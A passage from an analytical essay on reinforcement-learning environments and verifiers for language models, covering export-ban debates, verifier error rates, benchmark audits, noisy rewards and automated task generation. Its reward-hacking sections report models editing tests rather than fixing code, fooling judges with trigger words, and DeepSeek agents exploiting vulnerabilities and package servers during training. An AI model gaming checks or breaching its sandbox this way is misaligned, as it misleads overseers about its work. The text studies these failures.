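Opponents of a ban worry that it would hurt smaller American developers. Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that it would damage American open-source work, because only the two or three richest laboratories can afford to build their own networks of experts. Smaller laboratories can buy products that sales to Chinese customers help pay for. At current sales, a ban would cost Mercor only 2% of its revenue, but it could cost AfterQuery half. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in opposing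 restrictions, argues that they would raise costs for both countries and strengthen China's determination to become self-reliant. UniPat's fundraising does suggest that Chinese investors would readily pay for a domestic replacement.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Customs officers can count processors, but an environment is a file, and lawyers, doctors and engineers in dozens of countries may have written its tasks. If a rule covered only the finished product, a Chinese laboratory could hire the same people directly. To cover their expertise as well, regulators would have to specify which professional knowledge a person may sell abroad. Roko's Basilisk reports that Chinese regulators have discussed limiting exports of training data, and they may face the same difficulty.

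A ban would hurt Chinese laboratories most if it came while domestic environments were still poor. If the main benefit of buying American environments is to avoid months of testing, losing access might delay a follower by a similar amount of time with each new generation of tasks. The delay would shrink as Chinese vendors improved, and a ban would give those vendors more customers and a stronger reason to improve.

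## How reliable a verifier has to be

A model learns whatever its verifier rewards, whether the laboratory buys its environments or builds them. A verifier can mistakenly pass a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative). Followers can buy good enough verifiers along with the tasks if vendors can supply them. But if making good verifiers requires long experience of training frontier models, the leaders have an advantage that followers can't easily buy.

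### What each kind of verifier misses

| Verifier | What it can score | Usual mistakes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer check | Problems with one short answer | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | An answer key |
| Unit tests | Code | Pass faulty code that they don't fully exercise, or reject valid code that works differently | Engineers' time to write or check the tests |
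| Final-state check | Work done in a program, such as a finished workbook | Ignores how the model got there and anything outside the part it compares | The simulated program and a reference result |
| Expert rubric | Professional work, such as medical advice | Misses whatever the experts left out | Experts' time on each task |
| Model judge | Almost any answer, with or without a rubric | Passes answers that only look right | Running a second model on every rollout |

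*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted just 35% to 58%. A checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Acceptance rates also depend on a checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers.

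Unit tests more often make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong solutions. In one of the surveyed experiments, an automated attacker was given a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 28.5% of them it found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

Final-state checks also work outside spreadsheets. Barber and Denain describe a task in a copy of Airbnb where a model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. The verifier checks only the answer, so a model that picks a listing at random will sometimes be right. Gupta and Joshi report that the rate at which models exploited scripts that grade the use of software tools ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 frontier models.

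A rubric can cover work that has no single right answer, but skilled people have to write it. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics, according to Patel and Kourabi. A model then has to judge answers against the rubrics.

Model judges are the most flexible verifiers and the easiest to fool. On one set of mathematics problems, a model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Some judges have approved a response containing only a colon. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

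### Why harder tasks need better verifiers

Suppose a model makes 2,000 attempts at a set of hard tasks and succeeds in 100 of them (5%). If the verifier accepts all 100 successes but also wrongly accepts 5% of the 1,900 failures, or 95, then about 49% of the 195 rewards go to failed attempts.

With p as the true success rate and f as the share of failures that the verifier passes, the undeserved share is:

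f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

This assumes that the verifier never rejects a true success.

| True success rate | Verifier passes 5% of failures | Verifier passes 0.5% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 49% | 9% |
| 2% | 71% | 20% |

A verifier that works well on tasks of medium difficulty can be poor on hard ones, because there are many more failures to pass by mistake. To keep undeserved rewards to 5% of all rewards, it can pass about one failure in 19 when the success rate is 50%, but only about one in 1,000 when the success rate is 2%. If the verifier also rejects a fifth of true successes, the share of undeserved rewards rises from 49% to 54%.

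Verifiers may also be less accurate on hard tasks. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which worked without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. It also caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. These measurements come from outside RL training, but they suggest that a leader needs a better verifier than a follower does, because its model is stronger and its tasks are harder.

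### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Expert review did not remove all the faulty problems from SWE-bench Verified. To make the tests reliable, OpenAI had three software experts check each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and it kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

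That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set even if all the problems outside the audit were sound. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function, get_annotation, that the problem description never mentioned, so a valid fix without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description omitted.

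OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Investigator agents then examined tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 of the 731 (27.4%) were judged broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

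Some tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers most often chose this fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed some of the broken ones. They could have done so because the tests were lenient or because models sometimes find the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

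These error rates come from benchmarks and may not apply to the tasks laboratories train on. A test that rejects every valid fix lowers a benchmark score, but in training it only wastes compute. A lenient test does more harm in training because it rewards unfinished work. Still, many training tasks also come from GitHub changes and their tests, and at the usual price of a task, a vendor can hardly afford to have six engineers check each one.

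### When errors average out

A model can still learn when half of its rewards are undeserved. In the example above, 95 of the 1,900 failures earned a reward. If the verifier passed them at random, each wrong method earned a reward about once in 20 attempts, while the right method earned one every time, so over many rollouts training favours the right method. But if all 95 used the same shortcut, and the verifier passed that shortcut every time, training reinforces the shortcut as much as the right method.

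Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the random case for GRPO. They define J as the share of true successes that the verifier accepts minus the share of failures that it accepts. The average advantage of a success over a failure is:

J / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, the model improves. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments with a small model on Python tasks showed the same turning point.

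In the example, J is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the model should learn. But the wrongly passed failures also increase σ, which weakens the signal. Compared with a perfect verifier's signal, this one's is about 5% weaker when the success rate is 50%, 30% weaker when it is 5%, and 48% weaker when it is 2%. Random errors therefore increase the compute needed to learn from hard tasks, and a leader with ten times the compute can supply it more easily than a follower can.

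The most encouraging results come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts. When they did this 20% of the time, the model's average score on 90 other problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89% it reached with correct rewards. At 30% the score was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

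The way the rewards were corrupted helps to explain this tolerance. Reversing a whole group's rewards also reverses all its advantages, so a 20% chance of reversal leaves the average update in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength. Reversing the results of individual rollouts seemed to do more harm, even at a 10% rate, though this comparison used few runs. The test set also had only 90 problems, so the true losses could be larger than those measured. Plesner and his colleagues work at Handshake AI, one of the data vendors that Barber and Denain say now sell environments, so their employer benefits if customers accept imperfect verifiers.

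Some models tolerate wrong rewards less well than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key doesn't average out in the same way, because the verifier repeats it every time the model sees the problem. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answers that had led earlier researchers to conclude that models could learn from bad data, and found that about 16% were right. After they removed these, a model trained on the rest did 8% to 10% worse than one trained on correct answers.

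The wrong answers came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could easily produce them again. The model earned a much higher average reward from the wrong answer key than from the right one. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the same point that training reinforces a wrong answer only if the model can produce it. If the model can't produce it, the laboratory only wastes compute.

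Zhu and Kang found similar damage from ordinary human errors. They took 600 examples from a well-known dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original set than on the corrected set. Both sets had the same number of examples, so this is good evidence that checking a small set of tasks can be worth the expense.

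Researchers disagree about whether there is a safe level of error. Zhu and Kang found none. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used the model's common mistakes as wrong answers, but found little loss in most settings when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama and Qwen on graph problems did worse at 50%. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a threshold from someone else's experiment is safe for its own model and task.

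It can't rely on a mathematical correction either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) got better results by adjusting training for the verifier's error rates. But when Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections on wrong answer keys, it didn't make up for the damage, even though they supplied the true error rate. The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, but a wrong key affects the same questions every time.

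### When the model exploits the errors

Reward hacking is the most dangerous case because the model itself makes the verifier's error more frequent. Patel and Kourabi describe how researchers rewarded a robot arm for raising the bottom face of a red block, expecting it to put the block on top of another. The arm turned the block upside down instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes edited the tests in coding tasks instead of fixing the code.

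Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, put loopholes into a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier passed any response containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word. It still did the arithmetic, but because every response now earned a reward, training stopped improving its accuracy, which levelled off at about 64%, compared with 86% with an accurate verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

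A verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When Egashira and colleagues had it accept only wrong answers on one side of the right one, it made fewer errors at first but did more harm, probably because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less harm. A verifier that rejected every answer in English slowed training, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

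Extra compute doesn't fix a loophole in a verifier, since a longer run gives the model more chances to find it. A better verifier can help, even if the laboratory uses it only some of the time. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten mostly prevented accuracy from levelling off, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. Checking that often would be expensive if the better verifier were a panel of lawyers.

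A stronger judge may also help. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a small model judge, the trained model's score peaked at 70% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the trained model's score reached 87%, close to the 90% peak with the unit tests. They ran each judge only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

People who build environments try to find loopholes before training starts. They have a model attempt the tasks, look for high scores on tasks it didn't actually solve, fix the verifier and try again. For example, they check whether the model can look up the solution in a later version of the same repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called resistance to reward hacking the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

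Retraining a verifier once is rarely enough. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted empty or meaningless answers. Researchers retrained it on the phrases that had fooled it, which cut the average number of false positives during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all the collapses they had seen before. A new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

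### Faults in the rubric

Even when a judge applies a rubric correctly, training against that rubric can produce bad answers. Gupta and Joshi report on medical training in which a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet, with such errors rising from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria. A strong judge did not show this trend. Yet when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the model better at satisfying the rubric, but the rubric left out much of what made an answer good.

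A stronger judge can't fix that, so how the rubric is written matters too. In another experiment in the survey, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for models whose rubrics were written without them. This favours laboratories that can pay an expert to solve each task before writing the criteria. Users' ratings are a cheaper but risky substitute. Patel and Kourabi attribute GPT-4o's excessive flattery partly to RL on users' preferences.

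### What a follower can buy or copy

A follower can buy much of what makes a verifier good, including answer keys, reference solutions, tests and rubrics, and can pay experts to check them. It can also copy fixes once someone has found the fault. In one of Gupta and Joshi's examples, better-protected graders cut the rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the models' true success rate. In another, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

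A follower may also be able to use a verifier that no longer works for the leader, because a weaker model is less likely to find the remaining loopholes. But models of similar strength can behave differently. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two Qwen models then began to hack within 100 steps of RL, and their true performance collapsed. A Llama model of similar size hacked little or not at all. Followers that train on a stronger model's outputs therefore need to filter them carefully, or their models may learn its reward hacking along with its skills.

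Monitoring for such problems is harder to buy. A vendor can test a verifier on models already available, but it usually can't see what a laboratory's unreleased model does halfway through training. So the laboratory has to compare rewards with real success on its own model's rollouts and recognise when the two diverge. Anthropic reduced reward hacking in its Claude 4 models with better environments, clearer rewards and active monitoring. Patel and Kourabi say this took "immense amounts of expertise and know-how".

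This experience matters most to the leader, which encounters new loopholes first and has no one to buy fixes from. A follower that buys proven environments avoids much of that work, but it has to gain the experience itself on new tasks or where the leader built its verifiers in private. It is unclear how much this handicaps followers, because almost all the training experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey used Qwen models, most of them small, and none involved training on the long, tool-using tasks that laboratories now pay the most for.

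## Whether computing power can produce tasks and verifiers

Most of the cost of making a good task is people's time. If models can make the tasks instead, a laboratory that is short of them needs only a good enough model and the compute to run it. Gwern's argument that more compute produces more data would then apply to office work as well as to Go. If models can make only some kinds of task, the shortage remains for the rest.

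### Turning old bug fixes into tasks

Automation has gone furthest in coding, where programmers have already written the problems, the solutions and many of the tests. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-rebench* how they built a public collection of Python tasks without working on any task by hand.

They started with about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, each linked to an issue such as a bug report. The first filter kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a single issue, and it affected no more than 15 files. The change also had to add or modify tests, which are needed to score a model's attempt. About 153,400 candidates remained, and the pipeline split each into a fix and a set of tests.

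The next step was to get the software running. An open language model, Qwen2.5-72B, searched each repository for installation instructions and turned them into a recipe listing the packages to install and the commands for running the tests. It wrote up to three recipes per task. When a recipe failed, the model tried to correct it using the error log. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.

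Finally, the pipeline ran the tests before and after applying the programmer's fix. At least one test had to fail on the old code, which showed that the tests detected the bug. After the fix, every test that had failed had to pass, and those that had passed before had to pass again. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, about 14% of the candidates that had passed the first filter.

More computing power could probably have saved some of the rest. Badertdinov and colleagues also tried an agent that worked inside the container, installing the software and running the tests as it went. It sometimes did better than the fixed procedure, but they kept the fixed procedure because the agent used much more computing power.

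They had less success at judging automatically whether the tests were fair. After training on human reviews from SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen model agreed with the reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On whether the issue was clearly described, it agreed with them 79% of the time, no better than always giving the more common answer. Such labels can't replace the engineers who found the faults during OpenAI's audits.

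### Planting new bugs

SWE-smith, another system for making coding tasks, reverses the order of work. A model first installs a working repository, and the system then breaks it. Kourabi and Patel describe four ways of doing this:

- A model introduces a subtle error into a working function.
- A program makes a mechanical change, such as removing a loop or swapping the two branches of an if/else statement.
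- A model rewrites the current code to undo a real fix from the project's past.
- The system combines several bugs that it has already tested into a harder task that spans several files.

A bug counts only if it makes at least one existing test fail.

One installation can therefore support many tasks, and the original code serves as the correct answer, so no one has to solve a task to prove that it can be solved. But planted bugs may not resemble the ones programmers make. Kourabi and Patel think the two methods work well together, since old fixes provide realistic bugs and planting adds many more. They expect leading laboratories to combine them, using both private and public repositories.

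*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes two pipelines that Alibaba already uses to produce tasks. One turns recent GitHub changes into tasks. The other plants bugs in environments that other people have published and writes an issue description for each bug.

Both methods depend on code and tests that people wrote for other purposes. Compute turns this work into training material, but it can't do the same for a profession that hasn't published its work.

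### Environments that models write themselves

DeepSeek went further with V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the number of tasks of each kind that the company used to train the model as an agent:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
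| General tool use | 4,417 | Written by models | Written by models |

For the search tasks, one agent researched an obscure subject and wrote a question with an answer. Several other agents tried to answer it. A checking agent kept the question only if the original answer was right and all the other answers were wrong.

For general tool use, an agent built the entire environment. Given a category such as travel planning, it collected data from the web, stored it in a database and wrote tools for looking things up. It then wrote a simple task, a solution and a verifier. If the verifier rejected the solution, the agent revised the solution or the verifier until the solution passed. It then made the task gradually harder, adding tools when the existing ones were no longer enough.

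One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost no more than 350 yuan in total. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions takes a long search, but checking one takes only a few comparisons, so a model can write a task that it can't reliably solve.

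DeepSeek then had V3.2 attempt each task up to 100 times and discarded those it never solved, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a random sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of the model, V3.2-Exp, succeeded on 12% of first attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 62%.

DeepSeek also tested whether training on the generated tasks improved performance on other tasks. It started with a version of V3.2 that had not yet had RL and trained it only on the general tool-use tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use tests with environments and tools it had not seen in RL training. V3.2-Exp, which had done RL only on code and search, showed no improvement on these tests. However, the experiment doesn't compare generated tasks with expert-written ones, and the generated environments supplied only 5% of the tasks for the final model.

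*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) concludes from the technical reports of five Chinese model families, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, that synthetic data forms the core of RL for agents. This claim is common, but given the percentage above, it holds for DeepSeek only if "synthetic" includes questions that a model wrote about the real web.

Moonshot AI used simulation for Kimi K2, which came out several months before V3.2. *Kimi K2*, the company's summary of the work, describes a pipeline that covered hundreds of subject areas and thousands of tools, some real and some invented. The pipeline generated hundreds of agents with different sets of tools and had them work for simulated users. Each task had a rubric, and a model judged the results. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the pipeline produced demonstrations of tool use. Moonshot also trained K2 with RL, and some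 of the rewards came from K2 judging its own answers against rubrics.

Moonshot ran RL for Kimi K3 in 51 million sandboxes, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Each sandbox is a small, isolated virtual machine. The figure shows how much computing the rollouts required, but not how many different environments Moonshot had, because many sandboxes can run the same task.

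Some researchers have a language model imitate tools instead of building them. If the agent calls a hotel-booking function, for example, the model makes up a plausible reply. *SynthTools* (2025) used this method to produce 6,800 environments with 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks. Such environments are easy to create, but using them takes a lot of computing power because a model has to write the response to every tool call.

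*Agent World Model* instead has a model write working software, so a booking changes a real database and the verifier can compare the database before and after the rollout. The model designs the database first, then writes the program around it. When the model wrote the code directly for environments with more than 30 tools, the tools often didn't fit together.

### Whether generated tasks are too narrow

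Mechanize objected that generated tasks are less varied than tasks written by engineers and give weaker reward signals. DeepSeek's experiment counts against the strongest version of this objection, because the model's gains carried over to unfamiliar tools. The gains that *Agent-World* reported from training in generated environments also count against it.

The best results outside coding come from agents that search the web and write reports. For *QUEST* (2026), researchers at Ohio State University trained agents entirely on synthetic tasks built from tree-shaped rubrics. The paper reports that the largest agent, with 35 billion parameters, had the best overall results among recent open agents on eight benchmarks and nearly matched or beat closed ones. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also claims leading results on several research benchmarks, using a data pipeline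 without human annotation. Both sets of comparisons come from the developers themselves, and neither separates the effect of the tasks from the effect of the rest of the training.

Mechanize may still be right about the work that laboratories now pay most for. The generated tasks in these projects usually have answers that a program can check or facts that a model can look up. A program can check whether a trip plan follows a fixed set of rules, but not whether a client should take the trip. The tests may be narrow in the same way. One of the three in DeepSeek's experiment simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, so a gain there shows that a skill carries over from one simulation to another, but is weaker evidence that it carries over to real offices.

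Some newer projects generate tasks for work that is harder to score. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent reads a legal document and writes a question with a weighted rubric. A weaker model attempts the question, and a judge looks for signs that the question is too easy or poorly written. The agent has up to 15 rounds to improve it. Its instructions describe the acceptance criteria as "a quality signal, NOT a target to game", since a task-writing agent can hack its reward too.

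*Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to web design. It creates some tasks by deliberately breaking a page that the model must repair, much as SWE-smith breaks working code. But people still decide what good design is, because the project checks its scoring against expert judgments.

*Micius-Flash* (2026) needs experts at an earlier stage, to review realistic scenarios from semiconductor work. A pipeline then turns each scenario into environments and multi-step tasks. If one scenario produces 20 good tasks, each task takes far less of the experts' time. But all 20 will share the scenario's assumptions, so the laboratory still needs many scenarios to get much variety.

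In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics and that laboratories mainly bought human-made data. They saw considerable promise in having models write rubrics from reliable sources, but expected the quality to improve over the long run.

### Checking the tasks

A generated task can look finished and still be broken. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) requires the reference solution to pass before it admits an environment to its training pool. This check catches a verifier that rejects the reference solution, but not one that accepts everything. It also does little against a mistake that the solution and the verifier share, which is a particular risk when the same model writes both.

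Additional models can catch more of these faults. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), several different agents attempt each computer-use task. Their successes suggest that the task is possible, and their success rate measures its difficulty. A separate agent then inspects the environment before and after each attempt and compares its own judgment with the verifier's. Running this agent on every training rollout would take too much compute, so it is used only while the task is being built, and training uses an ordinary program as the verifier. The compute spent on inspection produces a better verifier and doesn't have to be spent again during training.

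*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that checking generated websites reduced both total defects and defects that made tasks impossible. But adding more similar models as checkers has limited value because they tend to make the same mistakes, as panels of model judges do.

Screening can also become a large expense. If a laboratory makes 100 attempts at every candidate task, as DeepSeek's filter allows, the cost per accepted task is:

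100 × cost per attempt / share of candidates accepted

The table uses Greenblatt's range of $0.10 to $1 per attempt and the $7.50 that Mechanize's projection implies. The acceptance rates are illustrative, and the table leaves out the cost of writing the tasks.

| Cost per attempt | Half accepted | One in ten accepted |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $20 | $100 |
| $1 | $200 | $1,000 |
| $7.50 | $1,500 | $7,500 |

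For short tasks, this is much cheaper than the $200 to $2,000 that laboratories usually pay per task. For long tasks, automation may not save any money. A laboratory can spend less by stopping at the first success, which takes about eight attempts on average for a task with a 12% success rate, but an impossible task still uses all 100 attempts.

Whether a task passes DeepSeek's filter depends on the quality of the model as well as the number of attempts. A task that the model solves once in 50 tries has an 87% chance of passing, while one that it solves once in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance. The filter therefore discards most of these very hard tasks along with the impossible ones. A stronger model could solve more of them, so a laboratory with a better private model can find harder usable tasks with the same amount of screening.

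### Whether automation will arrive suddenly

If models build better tasks, and those tasks produce better models, progress could become self-reinforcing. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argued that the benefits would arrive gradually, because models would be able to help people build mediocre environments before they could build high-quality ones mostly by themselves. Some people expect the feedback to cause a jump once models can build good environments on their own, but he saw no particular reason to expect a critical threshold, and even less reason to expect one within a year.

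He accepted that the cycle could eventually make progress faster than exponential, as could automating the rest of AI research. But he had seen little evidence of this over the previous year, though he admitted it was hard to tell.

Greenblatt also supposed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment. His rough guess was that, to do this work, a model would have to complete tasks that take people 24 hours, with at least 80% reliability. He expected this in perhaps three years, though he stressed that he was unsure, and he expected substantial gains from partial automation well before then.

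These expectations can be checked against DeepSeek's next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published about a year after Greenblatt's post, reports that the model is beginning to build its own training tasks but that this ability "remains far from perfect". DeepSeek trained the model to improve at this by rewarding it for tasks that were difficult and free of serious flaws.

For coding tasks, agents now do nearly all of the routine construction. One agent decides whether a project can run in a container, chooses a starting point in its history and designs the assignment. Another installs the software, writes the tests and removes traces of the answer. Several more attempt the task, an inspector reviews their attempts, and a repair agent fixes any faults before the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek re-examines a task each time a new training run uses it, because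 new rollouts may reveal new problems.

People still supply much of the raw material. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners use the latest model in their daily work and return records of that work, including the model's failures. The pipeline uses these records to imitate the software people work with and to recreate the situations in which the model failed. Some coding tasks also start from such records, and others start from popular GitHub repositories.

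So far, automation has followed the order Greenblatt predicted, with partial help first and no obvious threshold. If DeepSeek's description is accurate, his view that models would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own now looks too pessimistic for familiar kinds of coding task. But DeepSeek's engineers designed the pipeline, and its agents produce new examples of a known type, whereas Greenblatt's 24-hour estimate was about designing a new class of environment. Leading laboratories may be further ahead than DeepSeek's published work.

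DeepSeek credits better synthesised data and environments with "essentially all" of the gains from post-training. It kept the training method much the same, so it is comparing work on data with work on new algorithms. It also increased the amount of RL, and the model's scores kept rising as it did so. The claim therefore doesn't show that tasks mattered more than compute.

V4.1-Flash's remaining weaknesses fit Mechanize's objection. DeepSeek says the model matches closed frontier models on standard tests of agents but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. A lack of expert training tasks may be one reason. The model's small size is another, since it uses only 16 billion parameters for each token it writes.

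Capable agents also make environments harder to secure. During RL, DeepSeek's agents exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities and obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages. Models that are better at building tasks are likely to be better at finding flaws in them too.

### Whom automation favours

Followers can copy much of the work on coding. Badertdinov and colleagues have published their tasks and much of their code, and used an open model to write the installation recipes. Alibaba released the model and training framework behind Tongyi DeepResearch. *QUEST* also published its recipe, and relied partly on a public supercomputing centre in Ohio. In July 2026, Moonshot released AgentENV, the software that ran Kimi K3's sandboxes, under a licence that permits reuse, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale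 Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The most capable pipelines are less open. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* reports that the large developers it examined released neither their synthetic datasets nor detailed descriptions of how they made them. A follower can learn from DeepSeek to use separate agents to build, solve and inspect a task, but it still has to work out the prompts, thresholds and repairs itself.

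Leaders have stronger private models to write and check tasks, and more compute to screen candidates. They also have more users, which matters more as pipelines come to depend on records of real work, as DeepSeek's does.

But a follower has an easier problem. It needs tasks that its own model can learn from, and stronger models can already solve many of these, as GPT-5 could with DeepSeek's tool-use tasks. If a follower can test its tasks on a stronger open model, it needs far fewer attempts to confirm that a task is possible. A leader at the frontier has no stronger model to use, so it has to construct tasks with known answers, pay experts, or use a lot of compute to find rare successes.

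Automation is therefore likely to help followers most in coding and web research, where they can reuse published methods and check the results cheaply. In fields such as law and chip design, leaders and followers both still need experts, and leaders can afford more of them. Even in coding, a follower that generates its own tasks needs compute to screen them. Mechanize's example implies 320 training attempts per task. If screening takes 100 attempts per candidate and half the candidates pass, each accepted task requires 200 screening attempts on top of the training attempts. If only one in ten passes, it requires 1,000, about three times as many as training does.

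## What a compute lead is worth when environments are scarce

A small formula shows how far ahead a leader would be if it had ten times a follower's compute but no more environments than the follower. The numbers are round and meant as an illustration, not an estimate.

Let C be the leader's compute and E its stock of useful environments, both as multiples of the follower's. An environment counts as useful if its verifiers are sound and its tasks suit the laboratory's own model. The two combine into a single quantity, training input:

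Y = (0.7C^r + 0.3E^r)^(1/r)

The follower has C = 1 and E = 1, so its training input is 1, and Y is the leader's training input as a multiple of the follower's. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, 1% more compute would raise the follower's training input by 0.7%, and 1% more environments would raise it by 0.3%.

The exponent r sets how easily one input replaces the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and enough compute makes up for any shortage of environments. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes C^0.7 × E^0.3, the Cobb–Douglas form. Doubling compute then adds 62% to training input, however few environments there are. When r is below 0, the inputs are complements, so extra compute adds less and less unless environments keep up. As r approaches minus infinity, they work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and Y approaches the smaller of C and E.

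### What remains of a tenfold lead

The table gives Y for a leader with C = 10.

| How the inputs combine | E = 1 | E = 3 | E = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (r = 1) | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10 |
| Cobb–Douglas (r → 0) | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Complements (r = −1) | 2.7 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Fixed proportions (r → −∞) | 1 | 3 | 10 |

If the leader also has ten times the environments, Y is 10 for any value of r. If environments are equal but compute can easily replace them, Y is still 7.3. The compute ratio is badly misleading only when environments are both hard to replace with compute and more evenly spread than compute.

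When both conditions hold, buying more processors hardly helps the leader. At r = −1, with equal numbers of environments, a tenfold compute lead gives the leader 2.7 times the follower's training input, and even unlimited compute would give it only 3.3 times. If the follower had twice as many environments as the leader, the tenfold compute lead would give the leader only 1.5 times the follower's training input, and under fixed proportions the follower would be ahead.

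If the weight on environments were 0.05 instead of 0.3, equal environments would leave the leader with a Y of 8.9 in the Cobb–Douglas case and 6.9 at r = −1. Budgets suggest that a low weight is plausible, because in the Cobb–Douglas case a laboratory that can buy freely at fixed prices spends a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's weight. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. According to Barber and Denain, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments, which would be 2% of OpenAI's compute commitment. The true weight may be higher if a shortage of good tasks is holding spending down.

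### From training input to months

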